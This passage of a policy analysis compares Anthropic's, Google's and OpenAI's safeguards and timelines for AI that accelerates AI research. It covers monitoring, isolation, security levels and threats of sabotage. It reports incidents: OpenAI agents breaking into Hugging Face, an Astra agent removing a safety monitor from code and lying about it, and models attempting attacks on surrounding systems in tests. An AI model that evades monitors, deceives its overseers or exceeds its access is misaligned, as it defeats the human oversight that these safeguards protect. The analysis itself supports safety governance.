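return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

For the return to research, they compare how fast algorithms improve with how fast research inputs grow. They estimate that both roughly triple each year, which gives a return of 1. For the gain in capability, they use Epoch AI's capability index, on which each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points would have to at least double the developer's research effort, or about 15% per point.

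The actual gain appears to be lower than the threshold of 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Early that year, studies had not clearly found any gain from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x gain with the more recent Claude Mythos Preview. A 4x gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, research effort would have had to grow almost 12-fold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, though the loop seemed to be getting stronger.

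They consider the 4x very likely too high. Total research effort also grows less than staff output does, because experiments need compute as well as labour. Both points strengthen their conclusion. However, the threshold itself is uncertain:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5x | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | 1 | 15% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

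All three growth rates come from estimates the paper cites. The highest includes improvements made after a model's main training. If that rate is correct, even 9% would be enough. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop was near its threshold than that it was safely below it.

The estimate also averages over a period in which AI's contribution was growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that research gained far more from the step between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than from the one between GPT-1 and GPT-2, so the latest models may add more per point than the average. Self-reported gains doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best internal model in October. If that doubling reflected total research effort, it would meet the 15% threshold, provided that the newer model scored no more than about 4.5 points higher. Such self-reports can't settle the question, but developers could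 make the same comparison with better data each time they adopt a new model.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. AI may be much better at improving some parts of model training, such as how fast the code runs, than others, such as the design of new architectures. Suppose a system has two necessary processes that each use half of its compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. The system can then become at most twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

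The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms, where computers can check the results, but slowly at work that depends on scarce data or physical experiments. Society would then have more time to prepare for some threats, such as new biological weapons, but less extra time in cybersecurity. The developer's AI systems would also still get better at the skills they would need to sabotage its research.

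## Safeguards each threshold requires and when they fall due

Once Anthropic meets its research threshold, it must mainly do security research, keep records and publish reports. Google recommends a level of protection against model theft and requires an internal review before it puts the model to risky use. OpenAI requires better security at its High level, and at Critical it promises to stop development until it has specified stronger safeguards. Each company also lists circumstances in which it may do less, most of which concern its competitors' actions.

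### Anthropic's plan and its recommendations

For the research threshold, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do and what it recommends to the whole industry.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4 |
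| Misuse by customers | Become better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them | A strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Misuse by staff | Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour | Controls that even the chief executive cannot easily get round |
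| Misaligned models | Assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying its internal workings | A strong argument that models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |
| Misleading evidence | Publish Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews | Very high standards of evidence, in case AI systems have manipulated it |

Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ most on theft. Anthropic plans to complete research on security, but it recommends that the industry reach about SL4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale. It could complete all of its research without reaching that level. The two lists are closer on misalignment, because a developer would need tests and logs to build a strong argument that its models are safe. But Anthropic promises only to gather that evidence, which might be worrying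 and fail to support such an argument.

The SL4 recommendation could become easier to meet if developers reached a credible safety agreement. Anthropic would then base the required security on the strongest likely attackers outside the agreement, so members would not have to guard their models against one another.

Anthropic started on its plan well before it met the threshold. Its February 2026 roadmap of safety goals already included the security projects, the central logs and the stronger attacks on its own safeguards. But the policy sets no deadline for finishing them. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It says it will try not to lower goals simply because it missed them.

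### When Anthropic has to report

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The August report covered models as of 15 July, so the next is due by February 2027. In each report, Anthropic must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching industry recommendations. That would at least make any gap between the two lists public.

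Reports cover a model that Anthropic uses internally only if Anthropic judges that the model's risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition. A report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a model goes into internal use the day after that date, about seven months could pass before a regular report covers it.

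If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater research or sabotage risks than any it has publicly analysed, it faces a shorter deadline and must publish an analysis of the model within 30 days. The 30 days start from that determination, not from the model's first use, so a slow decision delays the analysis.

Outside reviewers receive Anthropic's report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before reviewers receive it, so reviewers can criticise the decision but cannot delay it. Anthropic says it will work towards completing the review before the board considers the report. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

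Anthropic's November announcement shows that these rules are ambiguous. They require outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic based the announcement partly on its overall pace and on future models, so it could have met the threshold without having a model it calls highly capable. In its plan for the threshold, Anthropic promises outside review without this condition, so following the plan would remove the problem.

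### When Anthropic promises to delay

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will develop one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or soon will. If all of them can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

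Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic would struggle to show that it was clearly ahead without public estimates of its competitors' pace. A single secretive competitor would stop the second promise from taking effect.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. If a competitor adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

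### What the 2025 policy required

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 was more specific. It required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that reached the AI R&D-4 threshold by automating an entry-level researcher's work. The standard was meant to protect models from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hacking programmes that did not specifically target the company. Anthropic expected meeting it to occupy 5–10% of its employees. The company also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

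For AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatic acceleration, Anthropic required at least its ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect models from theft by states. It said that stronger security might be necessary and that it also expected to require an affirmative case.

The two thresholds would have required very different amounts of new work. Anthropic had already put ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025, so a model that reached AI R&D-4 later would mainly have needed the affirmative case. The other threshold required ASL-4, which Anthropic had left largely undefined.

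In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who could obtain access to the systems that process model weights. It did so partly because it saw sabotage by AI systems inside the company, not theft, as the main danger at AI R&D-4. Its current industry recommendations do cover theft by such employees.

If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic would first look for an equally effective temporary measure, such as moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model with equal or greater capabilities until it had met the security standard.

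Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, set out in a footnote, that allowed the company to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

### Why Anthropic replaced the pause

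One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for restructuring the policy in February 2026 was that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

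Anthropic also found that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and now put more weight on competitiveness. Finally, it argued that a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND describes SL5 as "currently not possible" and says it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic decided against defining its later standards to be easy to meet because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

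The argument about competitors is the least convincing defence of the change, because the 2025 footnote already allowed Anthropic to respond to a reckless rival. Anthropic previously had to stop unless it could justify an exception, but the rewrite lets it continue unless one of two narrow conditions applies.

The argument that the safeguards are impossible is stronger, but it relies on RAND's remark about SL5, and Anthropic recommends only roughly SL4 at its research threshold. SL4 may still be very hard for one company to achieve, but the difficulty of SL5 does not show that.

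The timing is also open to criticism, because Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop in the same month that it said AI R&D-4 was becoming harder to rule out. Such a promise is most valuable when stopping would require a sacrifice. Anthropic replies that it was being open about the problem before it reached the higher levels. That is to its credit, but outsiders now have less reason to expect Anthropic to keep its current promises if doing so comes to require a sacrifice.

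Anthropic's account gives some support for firm requirements. The company says that having to meet the ASL-3 standard pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. It hopes public goals will have a similar effect, although a model can now go ahead even if the company misses one.

### Google's security levels and reviews

Google recommends RAND security level 3 at its acceleration threshold and level 4 at its automation threshold. It recommends only an enhanced level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so the strongest security recommended in its framework is for AI research. Level 3 may include measures that stop anyone from gaining access alone, and level 4 may include isolating the weights and better protecting data centres.

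Google recommends less security at the acceleration threshold than at the automation threshold because someone who stole only the weights would not get the workflows behind much of the speedup. At the automation threshold, Google accepts that exceptional security may substantially slow innovation, but emphasises that the whole industry must adopt such security.

Google does not have to follow its own security recommendations. Before it further develops or deploys a model that reaches a threshold, it must either apply the recommended security level or judge that its existing security is adequate. It may base that judgement on how other companies secure similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak security to justify its own. Google may also decide that the benefits of releasing the model's weights openly exceed the risks.

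Other safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on what a model can access, are due before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk use internally, with automating AI research among Google's examples of such use. Before either step, staff must write a safety case, an argument with evidence that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept it. Further training does not require this review and can continue while staff prepare the safety case. Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose the specific safeguards.

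Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear before a model reaches the main thresholds. The relevant level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google will then assess the risk periodically, including from internal use. If the risk is unacceptable, Google will add protections such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

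This new level could bring earlier protection against sabotage, because a model can reach it without being good at AI research. But Google does not require a safety case or recommend a RAND security level for it. Google still relies on its alert thresholds, not this level, to warn that research is speeding up.

Kavukcuoglu said in November that AI was helping to improve Google's models, so these safeguards may already be due. If Google decided that it had reached its acceleration threshold, its framework would not require it to say so publicly. Google says only that it aims to inform government authorities if a model past a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

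### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

For a model that is High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls. For one that is High in cybersecurity, it also requires protection against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The difference is surprising, since a model that helps every researcher would also be in wide use inside the company. It may matter little at present, because OpenAI has rated its recent leading models at least High in cybersecurity.

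OpenAI requires security controls during development, including strict limits on access to models, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, security staff on call around the clock and independent audits. It does not tie them to a RAND level, which makes them hard to compare with the security that Anthropic and Google recommend. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal decision.

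At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this requirement allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified those measures. But the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI would presumably also have to implement the measures.

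OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Google's, which allow Google to justify its security by matching other developers.

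### The first model at a Critical level

OpenAI has so far applied its Critical level only to cybersecurity. Its Astra model was the first to reach it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that lacked stricter security |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week training pause and said that its largest planned run was on hold |
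| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced this the next day and said it was introducing isolated test environments, restrictions on network access and better protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

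OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, it attributed the pause to both the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development for safety reasons. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical, but OpenAI's 18 August post said only that it might be.

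OpenAI acted earlier than its framework strictly required, but it did less than the framework's wording suggests, because it did not halt all development of Astra. It paused work that did not meet the new security rules, continued with smaller training runs and restarted a large run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. By then, it had put the new requirements in place, but it kept some smaller experiments on hold.

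### What OpenAI already had and what it added

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards the company had before August. Since releasing its first model at the High level in cybersecurity in February, OpenAI had trained models to refuse harmful requests, used automated filters and investigated misuse after it occurred. For GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, it added detectors that examine a model's internal activity. But OpenAI added much of the protection for its own research only as Astra approached the Critical level.

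| Protection | Before August | Added as Astra approached the level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal work | Focused on coding agents and the most advanced reinforcement learning | All use of Astra with tools |
| Isolation of research systems | Weaker separation, with some shared services | Stronger isolation, so that one compromised service does not by itself open the internet or other internal networks |
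| Refusal of harmful cyber requests in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% | Astra refused 91.5% |
| Attempts to attack surrounding systems in simulated tests | GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 56% of tests | Astra made none |
| Access to the strongest cyber skills | Rules for High models | A small group of testers first |

The share of harmful requests that Astra did not refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, leaving the filters about a fifth as many to catch. All these results come from OpenAI's own tests. Astra did not try to attack surrounding systems in one set of simulations, which is encouraging, but it might behave differently in other settings.

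OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards its released products had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The weakness was in OpenAI's research environment, which was less well protected than its products and is where an automated researcher would do most of its work.

Under the rules OpenAI announced on 18 August, automated systems check a model's actions and available reasoning for signs of theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise they are expected to pause the work. A suspicious run could therefore continue for about an hour. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, which leaves fewer chips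 for research.

The safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that they might slow or stop long-running agent tasks, even those unrelated to cybersecurity. At Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the model the most capable the company had broadly deployed, so many users would encounter these checks.

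OpenAI could not fully copy this approach for a model that reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement. It can train a model to refuse cyberattacks and give only a few testers access to its strongest hacking skills, but OpenAI itself wants the model to do AI research, so it would have to rely more on isolation, monitoring and evidence that the model was aligned. A halt would also set OpenAI back more, because it would stop the work that was speeding up its progress.

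On 18 August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework, in which it plans to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, and to involve outside organisations. Two weeks later, it still judged Astra by the two cybersecurity conditions it had written in April 2025.

### The safeguards compared

| Threshold | Main safeguards | When due | How firm | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
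| AI R&D-4 (Anthropic, retired) | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case on misalignment | Before further training or deployment | Required, with a promise to pause | Temporary measures; a less careful competitor |
| AI R&D-5 (Anthropic, retired) | At least ASL-4 security; probably an affirmative case | Before further training or deployment | Required, but largely undefined | A less careful competitor |
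| Research threshold in version 3.4: Anthropic's own plan | Security research, logs, alignment assessments and Risk Reports | Reports every 3–6 months; no deadline for the other work | Public goals, with firmer rules for reports | Anthropic can revise its goals |
| Research threshold in version 3.4: industry recommendations | About SL4, and strong arguments that models and insiders will not cause a catastrophe | At the threshold | Not binding on Anthropic alone | Delay promised only with a clear lead or if all relevant competitors are safe |
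| High (OpenAI) | Security controls | During development | Required | A less careful competitor, under strict conditions |
| Critical (OpenAI) | A halt until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards | On reaching the level | Required; applied only in part to Astra | A less careful competitor, under strict conditions |
| Stealth and situational awareness (Google) | Periodic risk assessments, and monitoring if needed | From reaching the level; before release or high-risk internal use | Google decides whether the risk is acceptable | Model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies |
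| Acceleration level 1 (Google) | Security level 3 and a safety case | Security before further development; safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Security recommended; review required | Security that Google judges adequate |
| Automation level 1 (Google) | Security level 4 and a safety case | Security before further development; safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Security recommended for the whole industry; review required | Security that Google judges adequate |

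## Whether the safeguards come before the danger

A capability threshold is useful only if the safeguards it calls for are working before the danger arrives. As an inequality, the condition is:

time to detect the crossing + time to build the safeguard < time from the crossing to the danger

For example, suppose a developer takes four months to recognise that it has crossed a threshold, then a year to build the security it needs. The security will be ready before the danger only if the danger arrives more than 16 months after the crossing. If the developer instead began building eight months before the crossing, it would finish four months after it, even if it was slow to recognise the crossing.

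### Detecting the crossing

OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level is met only after progress has run at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". Three months at that speed would bring 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, and six months would bring 30. These figures assume that the speed jumps straight to fivefold. If it climbed steadily over a year instead, it would average three times the 2024 pace, and that year would add another 36 months' worth of progress before the several months began.

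Anthropic's reporting schedule could cause a long delay, because its Risk Reports can be six months apart. At twice the normal pace, a year's worth of progress would happen between reports. At the 25x software multiplier of AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher, that gap would contain more than 12 years of algorithmic progress, or about six and a half years of total progress if compute grew as usual. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing an unusually risky internal model would help, but 30 days at that pace would still contain about 13 months of total progress.

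A report can also be out of date when it is published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. The August report's coverage ended on 15 July. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one each in July, August–September and September–October, so at least two came too late for that report.

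Measurement noise adds to the delay. In August, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The two figures are consistent, but nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's published estimate has a wide confidence interval even with a year of data.

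The philosopher Toby Ord infers an acceleration of only 1.4x from the same benchmark scores. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence.

Outsiders can take even longer to detect an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*, published in April 2026, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in 2024.

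If Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, its own delay would have been almost four months, which is shorter than that. At twice the old pace, nearly eight months' worth of progress would still happen in that time. Anthropic would shorten the delay by acting when it expects a doubling, as its policy allows.

Periodic assessments of the whole company would also help. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls them a more promising way to assess misalignment risks than evaluating one model at its public release. The same argument applies to research automation, because a developer's fastest progress may show only in unreleased models.

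### Building the safeguard

Protection against theft is probably the slowest safeguard to build. Neither Anthropic nor Google has set a date for reaching SL4, the level both recommend for highly automated research. Few firm public estimates exist of how long SL4 or SL5 would take to reach.

Anthropic's history gives a rough guide to how long SL4 might take. The company published its first policy in September 2023 and had ASL-3 protections in place 20 months later, in May 2025. SL4 has to stop stronger attackers than ASL-3 does, but it need not take proportionately longer, because Anthropic may not have worked on ASL-3 at full speed and AI can now find and fix security flaws. Still, reaching SL4 within a year would be fast by this standard.

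A developer willing to delay a model can do a lot of security work in a few weeks. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and according to The Straits Times it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic came to SL4 without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

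Monitoring is faster to set up. OpenAI began releasing Astra, with new monitoring and isolation, four weeks after concluding that it might be Critical. That was enough time for a first version of these safeguards, but not a finished one. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do more safety and security work, People Matters reports. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

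A developer may also wrongly believe that it has finished a safeguard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity reader's commentary on the report of the same name, notes that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen conversations. The time to build a safeguard should therefore include the time needed to find out whether it works.

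### From the crossing to the danger

The third quantity in the inequality depends on both the threshold and the danger. The next table uses a separate starting point for each danger:

- **Theft:** AI can do all of a developer's research, so a thief with chips but no researchers could use a stolen model to build better ones.
- **Sabotage:** AI does 80% of the research, so people have to check a great deal of work that they did not do.
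- **Outrun oversight:** AI progress reaches ten times its normal pace.

These starting points are illustrative, and the 80% is the most arbitrary. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can do serious harm well before that point.

Each cell gives the fast, middle and slow results in months. These are based on the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of Davidson's simulated times from 20% to 100% automation (0.8, 2.9 and 12.5 years), assuming automation rises at a constant rate. For example, going from 65% to 100% covers 35 of the 80 percentage points, so in the middle case it takes 35/80 of 2.9 years, or about 15 months.

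The assumed automation fractions are midpoints of the earlier estimates, with *a* at 0.6 and compute providing half of normal progress. Google's "substantially" is taken to mean 1.5 times the historical pace. In the last column, the fast case follows AI 2027, in which progress is already more than ten times the normal pace when AI matches the best researchers. In the middle case, progress is five times the normal pace at full automation, and Chan and colleagues' central figures imply that it takes about two more months to reach ten times. In the slow case, r is below 1, and progress never reaches ten times the normal pace.

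| Threshold | Assumed f | Theft | Sabotage | Outrun oversight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High (OpenAI) | 33% | 8 / 29 / 126 | 6 / 20 / 88 | 8 / 31 / never |
| Acceleration level 1 (Google) | 50% | 6 / 22 / 94 | 4 / 13 / 56 | 6 / 24 / never |
| Doubled pace (Anthropic) | 65% | 4 / 15 / 66 | 2 / 7 / 28 | 4 / 17 / never |
| Lagging indicator for Critical (OpenAI) | 84% | 2 / 7 / 30 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 9 / never |
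| Staff condition (Anthropic) | 100% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / never |
| Automation level 1 (Google) | 100% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / never |
| Leading indicator for Critical (OpenAI) | 100% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / never |

Using Davidson's longer median of 4.3 years for research tasks would lengthen most of the middle figures by about half. But automation speeds up over time, so spreading it evenly gives too much time to late thresholds.

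Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace of progress leaves enough time for the safeguards in the slow case. After four months for detection, the company would have about five years to secure its models and two years to prevent sabotage. In the fast case, detection alone takes all the available time. The middle case leaves 11 months for security, three months for protection against sabotage and 13 months to prepare oversight for much faster progress. Going by OpenAI's experience, Anthropic could have basic monitoring within three months. It seems unlikely to reach SL4 in 11 months if it starts from ASL-3 when it crosses the threshold.

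The later thresholds leave less time to prepare. OpenAI's lagging indicator takes three to six months to register, which leaves one to four months to prepare security in the middle case, and by then the danger of sabotage has already begun. The three replacement thresholds leave no time to prepare for theft or sabotage even in the slow case, because both dangers are already present when the developer crosses the threshold.

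OpenAI's High level leaves the most time. If detection takes the same four months, OpenAI would have 25 months for security in the middle case, which is longer than Anthropic spent on ASL-3. But for self-improvement alone, OpenAI requires only security controls at High, so it could reach the more dangerous levels without having built the other safeguards.

The theft figures are also too generous if the thief is a rival developer, because a rival could already benefit from a model that does half of the research. Under the assumed fractions, Anthropic's and Google's acceleration thresholds come at or after the halfway point, so each company's security has to be ready by the time it crosses its threshold.

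Evidence from late 2026 points to the middle or fast case. In an extrapolation of Anthropic's data quoted by Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. That would be about 17 months after the mid-July models, slightly more than the table's 15 months. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, called METR's findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

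The people who made these forecasts have changed their minds before, but the slow case requires progress to hit an obstacle soon. METR saw no evidence of a significant obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

### Whether building ahead solves the problem

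Thresholds might not need to give as much warning if developers build safeguards before reaching them. Anthropic's current policy partly works this way. According to GovAI, the company commits at its research threshold to pursue roadmap goals that it had already started working on. OpenAI likewise intends its High threshold to prompt early work on what it will need at its Critical threshold.

The six-week delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give something up for this purpose. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). No security incident forced the company to delay, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January.

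The timing is less encouraging because the delay began in November, about four months after Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold. At least some of the 18,000 flaws were probably present when it crossed. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic announced the crossing in its filing but committed only to evaluating the implications.

Safeguards can also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to degrade further, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them. He thinks AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If he is right, a developer that builds monitoring early will have to keep rebuilding it, with less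 time to test each new version.

Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, which Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as a binary trigger, so it is also unclear what happens if the early work falls behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the replacement a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, counters that the old commitments were never as binding as they looked.

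That answer is accurate, but it means outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement either way. The case that safeguards are being built ahead of the danger is reasonably strong for monitoring, which both companies have expanded quickly, but weak for protection against theft, because neither has shown that its security matches what Anthropic and Google recommend for this level of automation.

### Halting at a two-month time horizon

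Unlike earlier warning alone, a halt would delay the danger by stopping the developer's own progress while staff build the safeguard. OpenAI already promises a halt at its Critical level, but the critique of that level proposes a time horizon of two months (about 340 working hours) as a trigger that outsiders can measure.

That point may not be far off. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Reaching 340 hours, or about two months of work, would take about 4.4 doublings from 16 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons double about every 3.5 months, so AI would reach that length in about 15 months, in the summer of 2027. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, it would take until the end of 2028.

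A trigger in the summer of 2027 would come about a year after Anthropic plausibly crossed its own threshold, and in the same year that the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher. It could therefore come at about the same time as full automation, which is late for a proposal meant to act earlier than OpenAI's threshold.

Measurement is difficult too, because METR would need longer tasks than it has now, and people have to complete each task first to calibrate it. Having one person complete each of 50 two-month tasks would take 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Evaluators could extrapolate from shorter tasks instead, but they would then be arguing about whether the trend still held when a company most wanted to continue.

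A shorter horizon, such as one week, would be easier to measure and would leave more time for safeguards. But a week is 40 working hours, only 1.3 doublings beyond 16 hours, so at the faster rate AI may already have passed it by late 2026. Developers therefore have to choose between a time-horizon trigger they have probably crossed and one that evaluators cannot yet measure.

### Waiting periods before a model helps build the next

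Amodei's proposal limits how soon each model can contribute to its successor. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier. He wants the law to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

If every generation needs help from the previous one, waiting before using each new model limits the number of generations a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 365/14, or about 26. The next table also shows how much progress a developer loses during each wait. For example, if a new model would raise the pace from 2x to 2.2x the normal pace, a developer that keeps using the old model for 14 days loses 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 days of progress at the normal pace.

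| Wait | Most generations a year | Total wait over six generations | Progress lost per generation if the new model raises the pace from 2x to 2.2x | Progress lost if it raises the pace from 2x to 4x |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days | 3 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days | 12 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days | 18 days | 180 days |

A wait slows research only a little when a new model is slightly better at research than its predecessor, and much more when it is far better. This is useful in a safeguard against runaway acceleration. But a 14-day wait would hardly have affected Anthropic in 2026, when it finished its three internal models roughly six weeks apart. Such a wait allows up to 26 generations a year, about three times that rate. A 90-day wait would have forced the company to slow down or to build the later models without help from the newest one.

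The wait does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. A developer could take fewer, larger steps, or use an older model to keep improving the next one during the wait. It could also release a series of small updates and decide that none of them advances the frontier. The wait also does not protect a finished model from theft, since a thief would not wait.

The wait helps against sabotage only if evaluators have enough time to check a model for dangerous behaviour before it is used to train its successor. Fourteen days is too short for Anthropic's own procedures, which allow 30 days to publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model. A 60-day wait would cover that analysis and another 30 days for outside reviewers to comment on it.

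The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that by 84 days. The delay would be shorter if progress continued during the waits. Häggström compares Amodei's proposal to driving towards a precipice in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when the driver should stop.

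He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever other companies do.

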